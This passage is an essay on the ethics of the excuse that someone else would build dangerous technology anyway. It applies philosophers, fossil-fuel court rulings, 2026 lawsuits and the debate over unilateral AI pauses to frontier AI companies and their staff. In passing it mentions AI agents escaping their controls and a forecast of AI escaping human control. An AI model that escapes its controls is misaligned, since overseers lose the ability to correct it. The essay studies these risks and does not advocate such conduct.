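Williams's objection concerned the other person's role. In his second example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams accepted that the deaths would in some sense result from Jim's refusal, but denied that Jim would have made them happen, because Pedro and the captain have intentions of their own. He thought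 that the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative, and that most people who say this are lying.

Truman told his advisers "we have no choice" about the hydrogen bomb, and AI executives say much the same when they point to their competitors. A competitor may make holding back expensive or dangerous, but the executives still decide what their own companies do.

Williams accepted that consequences can matter. He supposed that the utilitarian was right about Jim, and objected mainly to the idea that this was obvious. George's and Jim's cases also differ in a way that matters for builders. Nineteen particular people will live if Jim accepts, and the captives are begging him to accept. By joining the laboratory, George would at best slow some research, and the people whom the weapons might kill have not asked him to join.

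### Groups that do harm together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong even if it makes nothing worse by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The two shots together harm him because he would have lived if neither person had fired.

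This answer fits the leading AI companies well. Each can say that the others would build powerful AI without it, but they can't say so as a group. However, Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that it is unclear what a group's duty requires of one member. A company that stops alone doesn't stop the others and may achieve nothing. A reasonable answer is that each member should make joint action more likely, for instance by promising to stop if the others do and letting outsiders check. Someone who defends building by pointing to competitors has a much weaker excuse if they also lobby against any rule that would bind them all.

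Kagan thought expected effects could solve most such problems without group duties. His example is a shopper buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens. On average, each purchase causes the farm to raise and kill one more chicken, so the shopper can't excuse the purchase by saying it probably made no difference.

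Kagan wrote about thresholds rather than rivals who step in, but the first term of the formula comes from the same reasoning. A 5% chance of preventing a very large harm can matter more than a smaller gain that is certain.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that nothing guarantees that the expected effect of one person's act will match the average. The two differed widely in the Bonn experiment with groups of eight. The average was one mouse per student, but the other seven were so unlikely to all refuse that the expected effect of each refusal was to save less than one fiftieth of a mouse. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) also disputes the appeal to expected consequences. Suppliers keep spare stock and waste some of it, so one purchase can have far less effect than the average.

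For some harms, there may be no single contribution that triggers the harm. Kagan adapted an example of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch seems to add too little current for the victim to feel, but together they cause agony. Kagan argued that some switch must make a noticeable difference. Nefsky denied this, partly because words like "pain" have no sharp boundaries, so the victim could go from comfort to agony without any one switch making things worse.

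Glover had dealt with such cases by dividing up the harm. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all the bowls end up empty again. Glover concluded that each bandit had still done a hundredth of the total harm.

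That is hard to deny about the bandits, but Kagan shows that equal shares can mislead. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth could use that credit to justify joining the other four instead of saving somebody else who will otherwise die. Equal shares are useful for assigning blame afterwards, but they are a poor way to decide where to help.

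Nefsky argued in a 2017 paper that an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference, provided that the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A company that commits to a coordinated pause could help in this sense, even if it later turns out that the pause would have succeeded without that company. But if a pause has no chance of happening, the commitment can't help to produce one. The strength of this reason to commit therefore depends partly on whether the technology is really inevitable.

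### Taking part in a wrong

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, regardless of how much difference their part makes. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned much the same without any one of them. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, none of them would be responsible for much of the destruction.

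On this view, an engineer who helps train a model shares responsibility for it even if fifty people were waiting to take the job. By comparison, when Rotblat left Los Alamos, others finished the bomb without him, but he was no longer one of the people making it.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin gave causation a larger role in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They thought an accomplice must do something that could at least have contributed to the wrong, and that sharing a group's purpose was not enough. But someone can be an accomplice even if, as things turned out, the wrong would have happened without the contribution. How much blame the accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong was, how freely and knowingly he or she acted, how much the act contributed, and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoers' aims.

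Their account also allows a person to be complicit and still make the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, some of its organisers took control of refugee camps across the border and diverted food and medicine. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other aid workers stayed because the refugees needed them. Those who stayed may have helped the killers to some extent, but that was one consideration to weigh against the lives they were saving.

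These accounts are a reply to an engineer who says "it would have happened without me, so I had nothing to do with it", but they don't show that building AI is wrong. Kutz could assume that burning a city full of civilians was terrible, whereas many people who work on AI believe that it will do far more good than harm. If they are right, they aren't complicit in any wrong and don't need the excuse. Someone who does need it has usually admitted that the technology is too dangerous to build the way people are building it.

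### Coal, oil and perfect substitutes

Courts have examined a commercial version of the excuse in fossil fuel cases. Companies and governments have argued that if they leave coal or oil in the ground, customers will buy it elsewhere and burn just as much. In terms of the formula, they claim that *r* is 1 and *D* is zero.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), an American appeals court considered leases for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The bureau had said that refusing them would not change the country's emissions, because power stations would get the same amount of coal from other mines. The judges called this assumption irrational. The leases would extend mines that produced about a fifth of American coal, and taking so much cheap coal off the market would probably raise its price and lead power companies to burn less. The court told the bureau to redo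 its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

Economists can estimate how much of a producer's output others would replace if it were withheld. In 2014 Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline would raise world oil consumption by about 0.6 barrels. By that estimate, if the barrel stayed in the ground, other producers would replace only about 40% of it.

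An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales and argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy coal from new mines abroad. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no good evidence that this would happen. He added that an unacceptable environmental impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause the same impact. Climate change was only one of his reasons for refusing permission. Others included the mine's effects on the scenery and on people living nearby.

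In the Urgenda case (2019), the Dutch government defended its climate policy partly by arguing that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's total. The Supreme Court still ordered it to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges said that each country was responsible for its own share, and that otherwise any country could escape responsibility by pointing to the others. This is close to Parfit's reasoning about groups, but it mainly answers the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter, not the claim that someone else would replace it.

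Courts in Queensland have accepted the excuse. Environmental groups objected to the Alpha coal mine, and the state's Land Court found that stopping it would not reduce global emissions, because power stations in Asia would burn other coal instead. The Queensland Court of Appeal upheld that approach in *Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith* (2016). Six years later, the Land Court heard different evidence about another mine in the same region, did not accept that other coal would fully replace that mine's output, and recommended refusing the mine. The judges in the two cases mainly disagreed about the factual question of how coal markets would respond.

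A US federal agency calculated that rejecting the Liberty oil drilling project off Alaska would slightly *increase* emissions, because companies abroad would supply the oil instead, under weaker environmental standards. In 2020 an appeals court threw out the agency's approval of the project, partly because the agency had left out how much less oil people abroad would use if the price rose. It had therefore not properly checked how much of the project's oil foreign companies would replace.

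These rulings concern planning and environmental law, so they don't settle whether the owner of a coal mine is morally to blame. But they do show that experienced judges usually want evidence for the factual claim that someone else would do it, and are rightly suspicious of a replacement rate of exactly 100%.

Replacement could be more complete for AI than for coal, because a company can copy a finished model cheaply, while every ton of coal costs money to dig up. If one company withholds a capability and another releases it three months later, customers may end up using it just as much. In that case, most of the benefit of withholding it comes from the three-month delay and from any chance that the other company would also have held back.

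### Suing all the builders at once

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Ali Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups complain that no other industry may "treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by the following day.

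The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and much of their evidence about the danger comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make the replacement excuse harder to rely on, because when *H* is that large, even a few percentage points' chance that rivals would not go ahead means that holding back greatly reduces the expected harm.

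The plaintiffs also weaken the excuse by suing five companies together. Google can't easily say that OpenAI would take its place if the same order would stop OpenAI. The companies could still point to developers in China, whom a Californian judge can't order to stop. The judge may also decide that the choice should be left to elected politicians. But if the plaintiffs can prove that the companies are breaking the law, "our competitors would do it too" is unlikely to be much of a defence, just as factory owners can't excuse illegal pollution by saying that another factory would have polluted the same river.

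The companies also face a legal risk if they agree to hold back together. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit whose plaintiffs claim that four of the companies unlawfully coordinated a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. A court order or law that applied to all of them could avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

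## Whether it is right to take part in order to do it better

Some builders justify their work by arguing that it makes the technology safer, rather than by saying that someone else would build it anyway. In the strongest version of this participation argument, several companies are close to building a technology that could kill a great many people, and nobody is going to stop them all. One company takes the danger more seriously than the others. If it is ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive, it can spend months on tests that a reckless leader would skip, publish what it learns, and warn governments while they can still act. If it withdraws, its founders will avoid responsibility for building the technology, but everyone will be in more danger.

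### Four conditions

The argument works only if all of these are true:

1. The technology is coming soon, whether or not this builder takes part.
2. The builder is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. Its care reduces the risk by more than its taking part speeds up the race and so increases it.
4. It will slow down when that matters most, even if this costs it the lead.

A little algebra connects the second condition to the third. Suppose that without the careful company a reckless one will win, and will cause a disaster with probability *R*. If the careful company joins, it wins with probability *w*, and its AI causes a disaster with the lower probability *C*. But the extra competition adds *a* to the risk, whoever wins. Joining makes the world safer only if

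*w*(*R* − *C*) > *a*

If *R* is 30%, *C* is 20% and *w* is 40%, the company's care lowers the risk by four percentage points, so joining does good as long as the faster race adds less risk than that. If *C* is 28% instead, the company's care lowers the risk by less than one point. A company can therefore be more careful than its rivals and still do harm by competing with them.

The short lags between AI companies support the first condition for any single company. To test it for several companies together, someone would have to see whether the followers kept their pace after the leaders stopped.

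Testing the second condition means comparing what companies do. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI executives are sincere, since they gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. That is good evidence, but Altman, Musk and Amodei may all have been sincere, and each helped to found a laboratory because he didn't trust the existing ones. It would be more useful to know how long each company tests its models, what it does when a test goes badly and how often its agents escape their controls. Evaluators with access to several companies could make that comparison.

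The best evidence on the third condition would be rivals' internal plans from before and after a careful company joined. Historians now have documents of this kind for the atomic bomb. Without rivals' plans, Google's hurried response to ChatGPT is only suggestive evidence.

The record on the fourth condition is discouraging. Nearly all the Manhattan Project's scientists stayed after the German threat had ended, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition was making the promise harder to keep.

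Lifland has estimated how much time some milder steps would gain. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. On generous assumptions, Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed only to an experimental wait of 14 days. If it kept this up throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Putting off a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. These estimates are very uncertain, but the delays are all far shorter than the many years he thinks the problem needs.

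A builder could make its intention to slow down easier to check by announcing what evidence would make it stop and letting outsiders decide whether that evidence had appeared. Without such a commitment, it can always say that the time to slow down has not yet come.

### The dispute over stopping alone

On 31 October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many AI researchers read, published *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition of SURA in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop building, whatever their rivals do. Employees who take it seriously must quit, even if they work on safety. A country that takes it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries keep racing.

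Alexander doesn't defend the race. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause keeps explaining that China would pause too, while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. *Against SURA* also puts a global pause first, as Plan A. But Alexander thinks this pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, it has had to fall back on what he calls Plan C.

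Under Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to stop and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the others catch up. If the careful companies have already stopped, they will have no lead to give them time for this safety work. Alexander therefore thinks that telling them to stop alone ruins this fallback for a somewhat better chance of a global pause. He also doubts that it improves that chance. He may be right, since Amodei's call for a slowdown drew so much attention partly because he runs a leading company.

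Whether this trade is a bad one depends heavily on how well the fallback would work. Suppose that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would prevent disaster 95% of the time, while the fallback would prevent it 60% of the time. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63.5%

Suppose that if the careful companies stop, the chance of a global pause doubles to 20% but the fallback's chance of success falls to 50%. The total drops to 59%, so they should have continued. But if someone thinks the fallback has only a 20% chance of working, falling to 15% if the companies stop, then stopping raises the total from 27.5% to 31% and is the better choice. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how two people who disagree only about how hard it is to make AI safe can reach opposite conclusions about what Anthropic should do.

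According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander holds that stopping while others continue makes sense only for people who accept some combination of four beliefs: that making AI safe is nearly hopeless, at least in a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and win a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied on 2 November. He agreed that a global pause might well fail and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubted that it would hurt the fallback if a few more companies or employees stopped. He thought it might if every careful person left at once, but he tentatively expected more moderate withdrawals to help even without a global pause. One of his reasons was that every advance in AI's capabilities brings the dangerous systems closer. If so, a careful company's work shortens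 the time it hopes to use.

Mowshowitz also has a moral objection. He thinks people need "a damn good reason" to go on building something that might kill everyone, and that doing so is wrong whatever the results. He adds that he doesn't usually judge acts this way, so he doesn't rest his whole case on this objection. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. A company that uses the participation argument does owe the public an argument for that claim, because its own value for *C* depends on it.

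### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the case for pausing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that announces it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It dismisses no one and moves people to safety research and to products based on its existing models. If no other company pauses, it starts training again.

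This limits what the company can lose. A company that resumes after a three-month pause has lost about three months but kept its staff and income. Alexander's fallback would be weaker but not ruined. Three months is still a long time when the leading companies are within weeks of each other, so the company might well come back in fourth place.

Irving argues that a company's promise to pause if the others do is not necessarily easier to get than a decision to pause alone. Many people would prefer the promise because it seems to require nothing until everyone has agreed. But a company that stops alone can define the pause to suit how its teams work. A company that has made a conditional promise must later decide, from ambiguous evidence about its rivals, whether the time has come to keep it, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Irving's own plan has the same difficulty, because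 a company that has paused must judge whether the others have really followed, but it has already stopped when it makes that judgment.

Governments have tried pausing nuclear tests without waiting for their rivals to agree. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Negotiations were already under way, and the partial test ban treaty followed within two months. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the Americans to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It had lost eighteen months of tests but was no less able to deter an attack. An AI company that paused would take a bigger risk than either leader, because its lead is short and outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion much more easily than a training run.

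China's response to an American pause is the hardest part to predict. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, China seems to take the security of AI more seriously than the United States does, and President Xi has said that AI must be "secure and controllable". But the phrase may refer mainly to control by the Communist Party, and a government can want that and also want to be first. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were too short to show whether even American rivals would follow.

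Some people who worry about AI also fear that a successful campaign would lead to clumsy laws or a pause that never ended. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks they have their priorities badly wrong, because regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. Grace compares the fear that AI would never restart to refusing water while on fire in case one can't get warm again. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, since nuclear power shows that an industry can take decades to recover from heavy regulation. But a delay of decades would be far less harmful than the disaster that Alexander and his critics are all trying to prevent.

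### Whether every side can say the same

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), on 28 November. He compares Plan C with an American technology entrepreneur's tweet, which he considers openly jingoistic. He finds Alexander's version much wiser and better meant, but he thinks that in practice both amount to the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do.

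Buterin takes his standard from *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, an earlier essay in which Alexander called fair argument an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin considers racing to build AI first symmetric too. Anyone who feels virtuous can do it, including the people Alexander wants to beat, and the world gets worse if everyone does. He adds that in many conflicts both sides have equally good reasons to think they are right.

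If five companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. The fifth may be right, but its leaders can't infer this from their own confidence, because the leaders of the other four are confident too. Only someone outside the companies with access to all five could tell them.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer to Buterin at length. Alexander says he is all for bargains that leave everyone better off. A pause that includes governments is his first choice, and a pause among the most careful companies is his second. He accepts that the second might fail. What he rejects is the idea that when a bargain fails, people should press the better side to surrender. He gives four comparisons:

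- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, though he thinks both American parties lie constantly, and he wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- He considers war evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to disarm, but not one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter and stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate the discussion there.

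Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, the forum where much of this exchange took place, published two comparisons on 3 December. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, having broken up the cartels' plot, should reward the citizens or punish them as well. In the other, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and so seize power, and another country races to make the same threat sooner to stop it.

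Pace identifies a weakness in Alexander's list. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger the Ukrainians, whereas a careful company could win the AI race and still kill its own customers. Alexander's comparison with disarmament is also inexact, because a company that pauses keeps the models it already has, more like a country that stops adding to its arsenal.

But Pace's question assumes that the government has already defeated the first plot, while Alexander is asking what to do when the reckless companies are still racing. If the cartels were about to take the capital and there was no army, many Mexicans might support the second militia, though they would be taking a terrible chance on its promise to hand back power. Pace's last example avoids this problem because the first threat is still active. An employee works for a company that does safety research while a competitor builds a doomsday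 device. The company then decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. In this case it is much less obvious that the employee should stay.

### Leaving and staying

Several people had made that choice before Alexander wrote. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

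On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had founded a non-profit AI safety laboratory the year before, published a call to such employees titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Alexander argued against leaving three weeks later.

Mowshowitz says that resignations with public warnings "obviously" work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported that public attention to AI risk surged around the time Coxon left. But the attack on Hugging Face had become public by then, and OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei called for restraint that month, so nobody can say how much of the surge Coxon caused.

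The effects of an earlier resignation are easier to trace. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from such promises. Kokotajlo then led *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control, which Vice President JD Vance said he had read. Rotblat, who had to keep his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret, had no such influence.

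Leaving one company can also help another. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Amodei hopes that competition for staff will reward careful companies in this way, though Bengio would presumably point out that Leike moved from one frontier company to another.

People who stay can share most of the fears of those who leave. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, though he was less sure about a partial pause. He later joined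 Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

The case for staying is partly practical. Safety researchers inside a leading company can study its best models months before anyone else, and they can object to a bad decision before the company carries it out. If the most worried people leave, less worried people will fill their jobs. Employees can also raise awareness without quitting, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, and outsiders may reasonably give it less weight.

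These reasons apply much better to someone who studies whether models deceive their users than to someone who makes them more powerful. Even so, safety work can speed up a race. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly as a safety method. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, the product that set off the commercial race. So a safety researcher who stays has to consider how the company will use the results, as well as whether the research is good.

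### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to sort these disputes is by what would change each person's mind. Irving would have a company resume training if nobody followed its example, so he and Alexander disagree mostly about whether a pause would spread and what would be lost in finding out. Whether resignations influence governments is also a factual question, as is whether a careful company's superintelligence would be much safer than a careless one's. More evidence could settle some of these questions. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it debated a related question by revising their statements in response to each other until neither wanted to make more changes. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer, which suggests that their values hadn't been very far apart.

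The demands in Alexander's definition differ because they apply "regardless" of what rivals do. Someone who accepts them on principle would keep them even after learning that rivals would never join a pause. That person thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even to reduce the chance of that happening.

Doctors in colonial America faced a smaller version of this moral question. During the Boston smallpox epidemic of 1721, Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people by deliberately giving them a usually milder case of the disease. Six of them died (about 2.5%), compared with about 14% of the people who caught it naturally. But his patients could infect others, so he was adding to the epidemic to protect his patients. The town's officials told him to stop, and he refused. In later decades colonial governments often allowed inoculation only in isolated hospitals,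 or when smallpox had already spread so widely that a few more cases made little difference.

Few people today would say that Boylston's successors were wrong to inoculate under those rules. So it can be right to add to a grave risk in order to reduce it. But the patients had agreed to the treatment, doctors could count the deaths with and without inoculation, and public officials decided what risk the neighbours had to accept. AI companies can't yet count anything comparable, and nearly everyone they put at risk is, like those neighbours, someone who hasn't agreed to it. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. A company that takes such a risk with other people's lives can claim much more credibly to be reducing it if it accepts rules that those people's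 governments can enforce, including an order to stop.
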